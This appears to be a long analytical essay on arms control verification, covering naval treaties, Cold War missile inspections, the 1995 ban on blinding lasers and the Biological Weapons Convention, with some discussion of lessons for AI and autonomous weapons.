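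Armies and air forces were much harder to count. Any state with conscription could expand its army quickly. French conscripts included skilled mechanics whom the air force could call up in an emergency. A factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers. British officials wrote of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation".

Inspectors could have checked all this. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials thought this had worked. But Britain would not accept inspections itself. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and if France had seen this, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the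 Philippines.

Jervis's theory suggests that states limited ships for a different reason, to restrict offensive weapons while keeping defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the British and American records. Negotiators raised the distinction, but each state described the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The naval treaties restrained spending on large warships for more than a decade, though states kept arming in other ways and Germany and Japan eventually abandoned the limits. The treaties set caps, but they may be only weak evidence that a higher limit is easier to agree. The visibility of the ships seems to explain more here than the size of the limit, because a complete ban on battleships would have been just as easy to monitor.

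Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Coe and Vaynman's model does not account for this, because it assumes that A will punish any breach it detects. If B doubts that A will punish it, better monitoring will deter B less.

### The Cold War, and how inspections became acceptable

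American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections on both sides' territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they could not accept such inspections either.

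Satellites allowed the negotiators of SALT I to reach agreement in 1972 without inspections. Satellites could reliably photograph missile silos but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles posed a harder problem because it set a limit of zero, and the missiles were small and carried on launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Officials later mocked this as the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. Washington realised that it did not want them in its weapons plants.

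Engineers found a narrower solution. A Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American experts designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could distinguish the two missiles while learning little else. Around the same time, Soviet political leaders came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him, and the two countries signed the treaty in December 1987.

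Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to the safer inspections and the new Soviet view of them. The proposed limit had also changed. The United States was offering equal ceilings above zero when the talks broke down in 1983, so the two countries failed to agree on a higher limit before they agreed on zero. It may have helped that both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, because a few hidden missiles would have changed the balance less than in a disarmed world. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) conclude more generally that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can change. They also suggest having a third party inspect and report only whether a state is complying, although both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets.

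Vaynman (2026) develops this side of the argument in *Enemies in Agreement*, using a new dataset and a closer study of the 1987 treaty and other cases. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states, and asks why some rely on intrusive inspections and others on little more than each state's own reports. She answers that governments often make agreements when they have become less sure about each other, especially after a change of leader or unrest in the rival's country.

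The effect of uncertainty depends on what the states believed before. Two states that trusted each other may have needed no written agreement, but when doubts arise they sign one with light monitoring, as a form of insurance. Now suppose state A was 90 percent sure that state B would cheat, so it didn't try to negotiate. If a new leader takes over in B and A's estimate drops to 60 percent, A still expects B to cheat, but a deal now has a reasonable chance of working, and A may take the risk if it gets strict inspections. Vaynman thinks uncertainty of this kind probably made the 1987 treaty possible, since each government was asking whether the other had really changed.

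*The Arms Control Paradox* (2026), by contrast, argues that uncertainty makes agreements nearly impossible. The two views may apply to different kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about a new leader's intentions could lead governments to negotiate, while uncertainty about what a new technology can do gives them a reason to wait.

Higher limits can fail too. The New START caps expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes the treaty as the last binding agreement that let the United States and Russia monitor each other's strategic forces.

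### When nobody can check the ban

According to Coe and Vaynman's theory, states will not sign a ban that they cannot adequately check. Some have signed such bans anyway, including the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union breached with a huge secret programme. Even honest states may look suspicious under such a ban. If state A cannot tell whether state B is complying, A has reason to keep some experts and materials ready in case B is not. B may then discover these preparations and mistake them for cheating.

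In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) asked what it means for a country to "have" a weapon. He suggested that Switzerland did not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. A nuclear power that dismantled its bombs would likewise keep the knowledge to rebuild them. It could also keep the material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought a responsible government would hide some, because it would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

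If a major war then seemed likely, each government would rush to rebuild its nuclear weapons before the others. The first to succeed could threaten its rivals into surrender or destroy their laboratories, and could call this self-defence. Schelling expected every crisis to become a nuclear crisis.

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Coe and Vaynman's formula represents speed with λ, B's chance of success in each round. If λ doubles to 0.4, A needs a detection chance of about 0.41 to deter B from cheating, even when cheating gains B only 7. Breakout would gain B less under a cap, because A would still have weapons to respond with.

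Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated the bomb. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, but wars end when armies lose, and a handful of bombs is a poor way to defeat an army. States that had agreed to disarm would presumably have accepted this. They would also have arranged to respond quickly to violations with conventional forces, and only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter. Bollfrass added that these two would not have disarmed unless their relations had improved.

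This may be right about a disarmed world that follows a long reconciliation, but it applies less to a ban that frightened rivals sign while they still distrust each other. Neither man could cite an example, because nobody has tried nuclear abolition.

A 2012 Brookings study is sceptical of abolition but doesn't oppose it, and calls for clear rules on how major powers might rearm after a violation. Such rules could make a crisis more predictable, but the powers would need to keep the means of rearming.

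Known violations have not always set off a rush to arm. Egel and Vaynman note that few other states followed when Syria used chemical weapons or when North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1987 treaty while Soviet breaches of earlier agreements remained unresolved. But in those cases other governments had some idea of what the violator was doing, whereas Schelling feared violations that nobody could see.

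With AI, the expectation of cheating is already an argument for going faster. Dodge and Hochberg say that China wants limits on AI because it intends to break them while the United States obeys, so the United States should move as quickly as possible and deny China the technology. They cite China's record on trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties, but these examples don't show what China would do under an AI agreement. If Chinese officials reason the same way about the United States, a ban that neither side could verify would give neither a reason to slow down.

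### Where the line falls

Two complete bans on the same weapon can differ greatly in how much inspection they need. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow, hard to disguise, and confined to a country's few large plants. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at any of its military bases and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Both rules set a limit of zero, but inspectors would have to see far more of a country's secrets to check the second.

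Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors watched reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not have the same access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman answer that Iran would probably have refused a deal that opened those bases, because the United States could have used what inspectors learned there to choose targets.

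A broader ban can also be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies would no longer have had to tell an army lorry from a commercial one, and mechanised armies would have taken longer to build, but economies would have had to do without motor transport. Lamberth and Scharre, who cite the trade-off as an obstacle to controlling military AI, proposed a milder ban of this kind, covering all small armed drones, whatever their software.

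New technology may change where a limit is best set, as satellites did for SALT I. But Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that tools which help a state check an agreement, including AI, may also help it spy.

A ban that is easy to check may leave out much of what people fear. During talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States and Britain wanted inspections because their instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union said that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. In 1963 the three countries banned all tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they did not ban underground tests and continued to carry them out.

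## Why has the ban on blinding lasers held?

States adopted the ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995 as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members can add rules on particular weapons by consensus. They acted before any army had used such lasers widely, which is why some people see the ban as a model for AI. Campaigners count the ban as a success, although it has no inspections and does not forbid states to build the weapons.

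### From science fiction to the arms fair

Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs. These lasers can accidentally injure people's eyes. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that in 1975 and 1976 American companies won contracts to develop lasers as weapons, first for helicopters and later for vehicles and rifles. Britain put a laser on its warships in the early 1980s to dazzle attacking pilots.

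Sweden proposed a ban as early as 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986 and failed. A few states wanted the weapons, and most of the others thought they were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC then held four meetings of experts on lasers, eye injuries and the law. In 1994 it published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

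Two new laser weapons probably helped the campaign as much as the brochure did. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered the ZM-87 laser for sale at an arms fair, and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on a rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. Doswald-Beck thinks these weapons ended the indifference of many governments.

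At preparatory talks in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense, William Perry. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for the LCMS. The next day Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and said that the United States would support negotiations. On 5 October, the day delegates in Vienna settled the wording of the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the Army to cancel the LCMS.

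States adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. It has 111 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025). The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* records that China joined in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States only in 2009. Iran, North Korea and Syria are not parties to the CCW. South Korea is, but it has not joined the protocol.

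### What the four articles forbid

| Article | The rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States may not use laser weapons "specifically designed", as at least one of their combat functions, to blind the naked eye permanently. They may not transfer them to anyone. | Research, production and possession, and weapons designed only to dazzle |
| 2 | States must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently with any laser system, including by training their troops. | Which precautions are feasible |
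| 3 | The ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. | Accidents with rangefinders, and perhaps attacks on binoculars and gunsights |
| 4 | Permanent blindness means an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. | Lesser injuries and, on a literal reading, the loss of one eye |

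Delegates argued at length over the word "specifically". The Americans said it covered any weapon with blinding as one of its functions, but the French took it to mean "exclusively". At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators wrote the American meaning into Article 1. Otherwise, a state could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second purpose.

An earlier draft would also have forbidden soldiers to blind people with any laser "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that they should worry more about the victims. The compromise was Article 2, which requires states to take feasible precautions against blinding people. Protocol IV therefore bans one category of weapon outright and sets a conditional rule for all other military lasers.

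Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Austria proposed that states at least consult each other about compliance problems, but the delegates ran out of time for that as well.

Delegations struggled even to define blindness. The definition used 20/200 vision, which means a person has to stand 20 feet away to see what others see from 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale suited cataracts, which blur vision, but not lasers, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations kept the number anyway because they wanted a way to establish whether someone had broken the rule. One added that its weapons designers needed the number.

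### A line that nobody can see

An observer can't tell a forbidden laser from a permitted one by looking at it. Norinco advertised that the ZM-87 could injure eyes at two to three kilometres and dazzle them at up to ten. Another company could sell a very similar device as a dazzler, and its legality would depend on what the designers intended. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) concedes that technical characteristics don't distinguish laser weapons from rangefinders either, and proposes judging them by function, mission and intent.

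The exception for optical equipment is just as awkward. If a soldier aims a laser at someone using binoculars, the lenses concentrate the beam on the person's retina without damage to the binoculars. Arkin concluded that the protocol, read literally, forbids only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck answered that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate, not a side effect.

American practice was at first stricter than this exception required. The Pentagon had always described the LCMS as a weapon against optics, and Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had worded his policy to protect it, but he cancelled the weapon a month later.

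But some officials tried to read the ban narrowly. In November 1995 a US Army legal memorandum argued that states had meant to ban only mass blinding, which would have left soldiers free to blind individuals. Two members of Congress complained, and Perry rejected the argument the following May. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use. So a ban on use can discourage production, although a rival has to trust such assurances.

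In *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998), Human Rights Watch warned that dazzlers might be blinding weapons "in disguise" and said the Pentagon appeared to be adapting some of its earlier blinding lasers for use as dazzlers. People expect this kind of gradual loosening from flexible rules, but here it happened at the edge of a complete ban.

### Has anyone broken it?

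Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum for CCW delegates, says that no one has ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The claim about production is hard to reconcile with the ZM-87, a laser weapon that Norinco had marketed, although there were signs by 1996 that the company had withdrawn it from sale. Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006), a short summary of a newspaper article, says that the protocol had not stopped the American military from developing such weapons, but it may have been counting dazzlers, which are meant to impair vision only temporarily. The two sources could disagree about what had happened or only about which weapons count as blinding lasers, and the protocol has no inspectors to resolve the question.

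A soldier's eye injury does not prove that an enemy attacked him with a blinding laser, because an enemy rangefinder or his own side could also have caused it. In the 1980s American officials said that a laser on a Soviet ship had impaired a co-pilot's sight for ten minutes, but two laser experts doubted the account, partly because nobody else on the aircraft had seen a bright light. During the Gulf War an American soldier suffered laser burns to his eyes in an exercise among friendly forces.

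Several armed forces are now building high-energy lasers to burn through drones. Article 1 doesn't cover most of these lasers because they are designed to destroy objects, but states must still take precautions to avoid blinding people with them. Probably the most anyone can say with confidence is that the mass blinding campaigners feared has not happened. That is a good result, but it doesn't prove that every state has complied.

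### Was there an arms race to stop?

There were signs of an arms race in blinding lasers. In 1987 Caspar Weinberger, then the US secretary of defense, warned that the Soviet Union could deploy lasers against people, and the Pentagon sped up its research into countering them. By the 1990s the Marine Corps was worried that enemy lasers would blind any marine who used binoculars, so it asked for a laser weapon of its own. Human Rights Watch suggested that exaggerated fears of enemy lasers were driving work on "countermeasures", and that this work could produce the weapons the military feared, a pattern close to a textbook security dilemma.

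The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in June 1989 not to use lasers in peacetime in ways that could harm each other's forces. Peters notes that Soviet ships were involved in four more laser incidents with American aircraft that autumn "in spite of the treaty", though the agreement did not take effect until January 1990.

Any race to build blinding lasers was slow. The United States had spent an estimated $400 million over about twenty years without fully fielding one, and Human Rights Watch believed that no other country had fielded them in significant numbers. By 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed. The ban and the campaign for it may well have prevented a race, since the U.S. Army had planned to buy about 2,500 of the LCMS and other countries might have copied it, but they did not have to stop one between two frightened rivals already producing the weapon in quantity.

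The ban also didn't remove the threat the Marine Corps feared. After 1998, marines using binoculars still had to worry about enemy rangefinders. The Corps had pointed out that cheap, simple changes could turn any laser into a weapon, and about thirty countries had military lasers of some kind. American military medical analysts thought that tank rangefinders or other lasers had probably injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War, possibly on purpose.

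### Why states gave it up

Timing helped the campaign for a ban, which succeeded in the short period when the weapons were real enough to alarm people but armies did not yet rely on them. In July 1995 the US Army still had no specific tactics or doctrine for laser weapons, so no commander had built a plan around them. In 1986 the campaign had come too early, when few governments believed in the threat.

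Two older bans show that acting early is not enough. In 1868 nineteen states agreed at St Petersburg not to use explosive bullets weighing less than 400 grams. When Britain later made bullets that expanded instead of exploding, other states argued that these broke the spirit of the agreement and banned them too in 1899. The original rule has gone mostly unchallenged.

In 1899 states also agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane came in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. The balloon ban and the laser ban both came before the weapons were much use, but only aircraft soon became very useful.

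Military value therefore seems to matter more than timing. A laser operator needs a clear line of sight to the target and cannot easily tell whether the beam has hit, or by how much it missed. The LCMS did badly in early field tests because it was too heavy. A senior Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. But officials who have just given up a weapon have a reason to call it useless, and earlier Army studies had called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers". The Marine Corps ranked its proposed laser fourteenth among its 29 close-combat equipment needs. The weapon had some value, but not enough for the services to win the argument for keeping it.

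Armies also had substitutes. Army lawyers had defended blinding lasers by saying that soldiers would use them only at ranges where lawful weapons could injure or kill the same person. If so, the Army could manage without blinding lasers. The protocol also let armies keep their laser rangefinders and bomb-guiding lasers, which they valued far more.

It is harder to judge how much the horror of blindness has helped the ban hold. American delegates often said that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Peters replies that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while a blinded soldier never does. Inter Press Service reported at the time that soldiers especially fear being blinded. Lodal said that many people in the Pentagon were uncomfortable with the idea,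 so horror probably made a difference there. But the ICRC had been describing the injuries for years before the United States changed its position.

Self-interest may also have helped the ban hold. Experts at one of the ICRC's meetings predicted that rich countries would have these weapons to themselves for twenty or thirty years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks this helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. But the ICRC may have overstated how quickly the weapons would spread. It told delegates that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, but each LCMS cost at least $85,000.

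A single case cannot show which of these reasons mattered most. Together they meant that states lost little by giving up the weapon, so the selection problem is severe for this ban. They also help explain why the ban could hold without inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that would gain little by cheating needs little monitoring.

The case allows a rough comparison between a ban and a case-by-case rule, because the case-by-case rule came first. International law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and each state applied that test to its own weapons. US Army lawyers did so in 1988 and 1994, and both times found blinding soldiers with lasers lawful. Sweden and India thought it was illegal. Protocol IV replaced this argument with a specific rule, and when an Army lawyer tried to reopen the question, Perry could point to that rule. But Perry had changed American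 policy before the protocol existed, so the same political pressure may have produced both the ban and the restraint.

### A model for autonomous weapons?

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013. In 2015, Human Rights Watch argued that they should ban these weapons before anyone used them, as they had done with blinding lasers. It said both kinds of weapon raised fears that they would offend the public conscience, harm civilians and spread to repressive governments and armed groups. It also argued that a specific ban would settle disputes about what existing law allows. In its view, autonomous weapons threaten civilians far more than lasers did, which makes the case for a ban stronger.

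Some governments also feared that a ban would hold back useful technology. The laser ban avoided this because it didn't cover rangefinders and other lasers. Human Rights Watch proposes to do the same for autonomy by forbidding only research that is explicitly meant for fully autonomous weapons or can serve no other purpose. Self-driving cars and remotely controlled drones would remain legal.

Critics of the comparison between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons argue that autonomy is much broader than blinding, much more useful and harder to see. The last objection is the weakest, because nobody can see whether a laser crosses the line in Protocol IV either. Autonomy is harder to detect in one way, though, because a laser leaves a distinctive injury, whereas a person killed by a drone that chose its own target has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone.

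A more serious difference is how useful the forbidden purpose is to armies. They could give up blinding people with lasers and keep the laser technology they wanted. A ban on autonomous weapons would forbid finding and attacking targets without waiting for a human, which is what many armies want the technology for. The United States regards it as indispensable to future wars and has consistently opposed a ban. The greater danger to civilians is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not make armies more willing to accept one.

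The chance to act early is also passing. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Ukraine's interceptors already steer themselves, so the step to choosing a target is much shorter than it was then.

A closer parallel to Protocol IV would be a ban on a narrow kind of autonomous weapon that armies can do without, with looser rules for the rest. For example, states might give up small drones designed to hunt individual people but keep their interceptors. The history of the laser ban makes such an agreement look possible, as long as armies can do without these drones about as easily as they could do without blinding lasers.

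## What did the ban on biological weapons achieve without inspections?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty among many countries to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Like the protocol on blinding lasers, it has no inspectors, but unlike that protocol, it forbids states to make or keep the weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, secretly broke it on an enormous scale.

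### Two rules on one day

President Nixon gave up biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his decision, renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological warfare, limited the American programme to defensive research and required the secretary of defense to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Nixon said publicly that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the weapons' limited military usefulness also counted against them.

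In the same memorandum, the United States promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but it kept a stockpile to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The government thus adopted something close to a categorical ban for biological weapons and a conditional rule for chemical weapons.

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, negotiators had always handled them together with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two but changed its position in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final wording. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that they cut the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. States began signing the treaty on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

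### A ban on purposes

In Article I, each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise also covers any weapon or other device that someone has designed to spread them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The full text appears in a volume from the National Academies Press.

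Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to ones that nobody could have made in 1972. If the negotiators had listed forbidden germs instead, the list would have gone out of date and got in the way of doctors and vaccine makers, who need to work with dangerous germs.

The drawback is that a laboratory can hold the same germ legally or illegally, depending on its purpose and how much it needs. The ban is absolute in form, but applying it takes the kind of judgement people associate with case-by-case rules. An inspector who found a culture of anthrax would have to ask what it was for, whereas a forbidden missile was in itself a violation of the 1987 treaty.

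A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could each veto an investigation, so none of them had much to fear from one.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, the programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* counts about fifty centres, some of which did other work too, and says that thousands of weapons scientists lost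 their jobs or much of their work after the Soviet Union fell.

At least seven or eight of the plants were mainly on standby for war. If Moscow had given the order, they could together have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year. The programme therefore had a breakout capability built in, and the Soviet Union could keep its stockpile much smaller than its wartime capacity.

In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. Anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected the laboratory but had no right to inspect it, and Western scientists argued about the cause for years. After the Soviet collapse, outside researchers traced the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory.

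In their standard 2012 history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". The Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, titled *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes this verdict.

It took insiders to settle the matter. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major laboratory, defected to Britain. The American and British governments privately asked Moscow to end the programme in March 1990, and raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times over the next sixteen months. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. In 1986 the Politburo had discussed a proposal to destroy the stockpile and keep the rest of the programme,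 at about the time the same leaders were preparing to let American inspectors into a missile factory.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says the full size of the Soviet programme became known only through defections in 1989 and 1992. The second defector, Kenneth Alibek, later discussed the programme publicly, including in an interview for Tucker's *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union* (1999).

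In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised to shut it down. In September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military laboratories to visits, but the talks on how to do this ended in 1996 without result. Western aid programmes did get outsiders into the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which turned out to be doing civilian work. Three military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was no way to know whether they were still working on weapons. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back on Yeltsin's admission and says that the Soviet research was always defensive.

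### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

If Soviet leaders expanded their programme because they thought the United States had secretly kept its own, the expansion looks like the result of a security dilemma, and inspections of American laboratories might have helped. The United States gave them reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling Moscow that the United States was continuing a covert weapons programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. Garthoff asks in the subtitle of *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

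Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But in his 2014 paper, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be right if the false reports enlarged one part of a programme that would have grown anyway.

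His later conclusion rests mainly on interviews with former officials and scientists. He also notes that Central Committee documents never mention the deception, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, and officials writing fifteen years after a decision might have no reason to mention what prompted it.

Soviet distrust had other sources besides the double agent. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the US Army's former biological weapons laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas reports that the KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the Americans were still working on biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. If anyone pointed to the closed American laboratories, officials could answer that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which a tour of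 an empty building could not disprove. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the Americans had stopped but didn't necessarily pass this on.

There is also good evidence that the Soviet programme had motives that had little to do with fear. It began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. By the late 1960s some Soviet officers thought it was useless, given the country's growing nuclear strength. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious biochemist, rescued it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten drugs but would give full support to one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but many former weapons scientists agreed that he had won over the leadership.

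He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme and wanted to keep it. The two could argue that the Americans were bound to use the new biology for weapons. China was another consideration, and many of the scientists named it as the likely target. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that better relations with the West would give the Soviet Union time to build up its military and gain the advantage by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas adds that Soviet leaders had good reason to expect they could keep the programme secret.

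Much of this is inference, because the documents from the time of the decision remain classified and the scientists who talked were not senior enough to have seen them. The most likely explanation is that some Soviet leaders really feared American science, while scientists, generals and intelligence officers exaggerated the danger to get money. Inspections in the United States would have weakened the case for the programme but might not have changed the decision, because the people making that case would still have wanted the programme.

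### One side arms, the other does not notice

The Soviet Union expanded its work after signing the treaty, so the treaty clearly did not slow it. The treaty did not stop the American programme either, because Nixon had already ended it. The competition was one-sided for most of the next two decades.

The Soviet programme was also hidden, and it did not set off an arms race partly because Washington saw too little to respond in kind. The calm was fragile, and it also depended on a nuclear arsenal that made the United States feel safe enough without germ weapons. But when Pasechnik revealed the programme, the United States told the Soviet Union to stop and did not restart its own. That is better evidence that the ban restrained the United States, although the Soviet Union was by then falling apart and an American build-up would have been hard to justify.

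Nixon's separate rule for chemical weapons offers a rough comparison. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, said after the Cold War that chemical weapons had lost most of their importance, but that the Soviet Union could not let the United States be superior and so matched its agents and delivery systems. He put the Soviet arsenal in the thousands of tons and said it was only for retaliation. Senior American officials worried, partly because of Soviet deception, that the Soviet Union was ahead. Each government said it needed chemical weapons because the other had them, as one would expect in an arms spiral, whereas only one side kept a biological arsenal.

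The comparison favours the ban if the aim is fewer weapons overall, but an American general who knew the facts might have preferred the chemical rule. The comparison is also loose, since the United States gave up biological weapons partly because it valued them less than chemical ones.

Secrecy also changed what the Soviet weapons were useful for. Zilinskas points out that a country cannot deter anyone with weapons it denies having. A hidden stockpile was mostly useful for surprising an enemy in war, whereas an open one might have been for retaliation, as Danilevich claimed of the chemical stockpile. The ban may therefore have discouraged states that wanted biological weapons for defense more than it discouraged states that planned to use them.

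### When defence looks like attack

Nixon's memorandum limited the American programme to defence, but it allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where this was necessary to work out what defences were needed. The treaty also allows protective work. In September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that the US government had been secretly copying the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat.

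The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* describes projects by the Pentagon and the CIA. The last column of the table is an inference about how another country might have interpreted each project.

| Project | Stated or apparent purpose | How a rival might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon research connected with the military's anthrax vaccine | To find out whether the vaccine would protect troops against a new threat | Work on a weapon that could defeat vaccines |
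| A small germ factory in Nevada, which the Pentagon built from commercially available materials and planned to use for harmless substitutes | To learn how easily someone else could build a real one | A trial run for production |
| A CIA copy of a Soviet germ bomblet | To study a weapon that the agency feared was for sale abroad | Development of a means of delivery |

Many experts thought the projects broke the spirit of the treaty, if not the letter. The two Pentagon projects could count as protective research. The CIA's bomblet is harder to defend, because Article I makes an exception for protective purposes in its clause on germs but not in its clause on weapons. The CIA could reply that it had not designed its copy for hostile purposes, which may well be true, but a foreign government would have had to take the CIA's word for it.

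If American intelligence had discovered that Russia had a secret factory and a copy of an American bomblet, it would probably have called them violations of the ban. Secrecy made the American projects look worse, but publishing the results could have shown an enemy where the vaccine failed.

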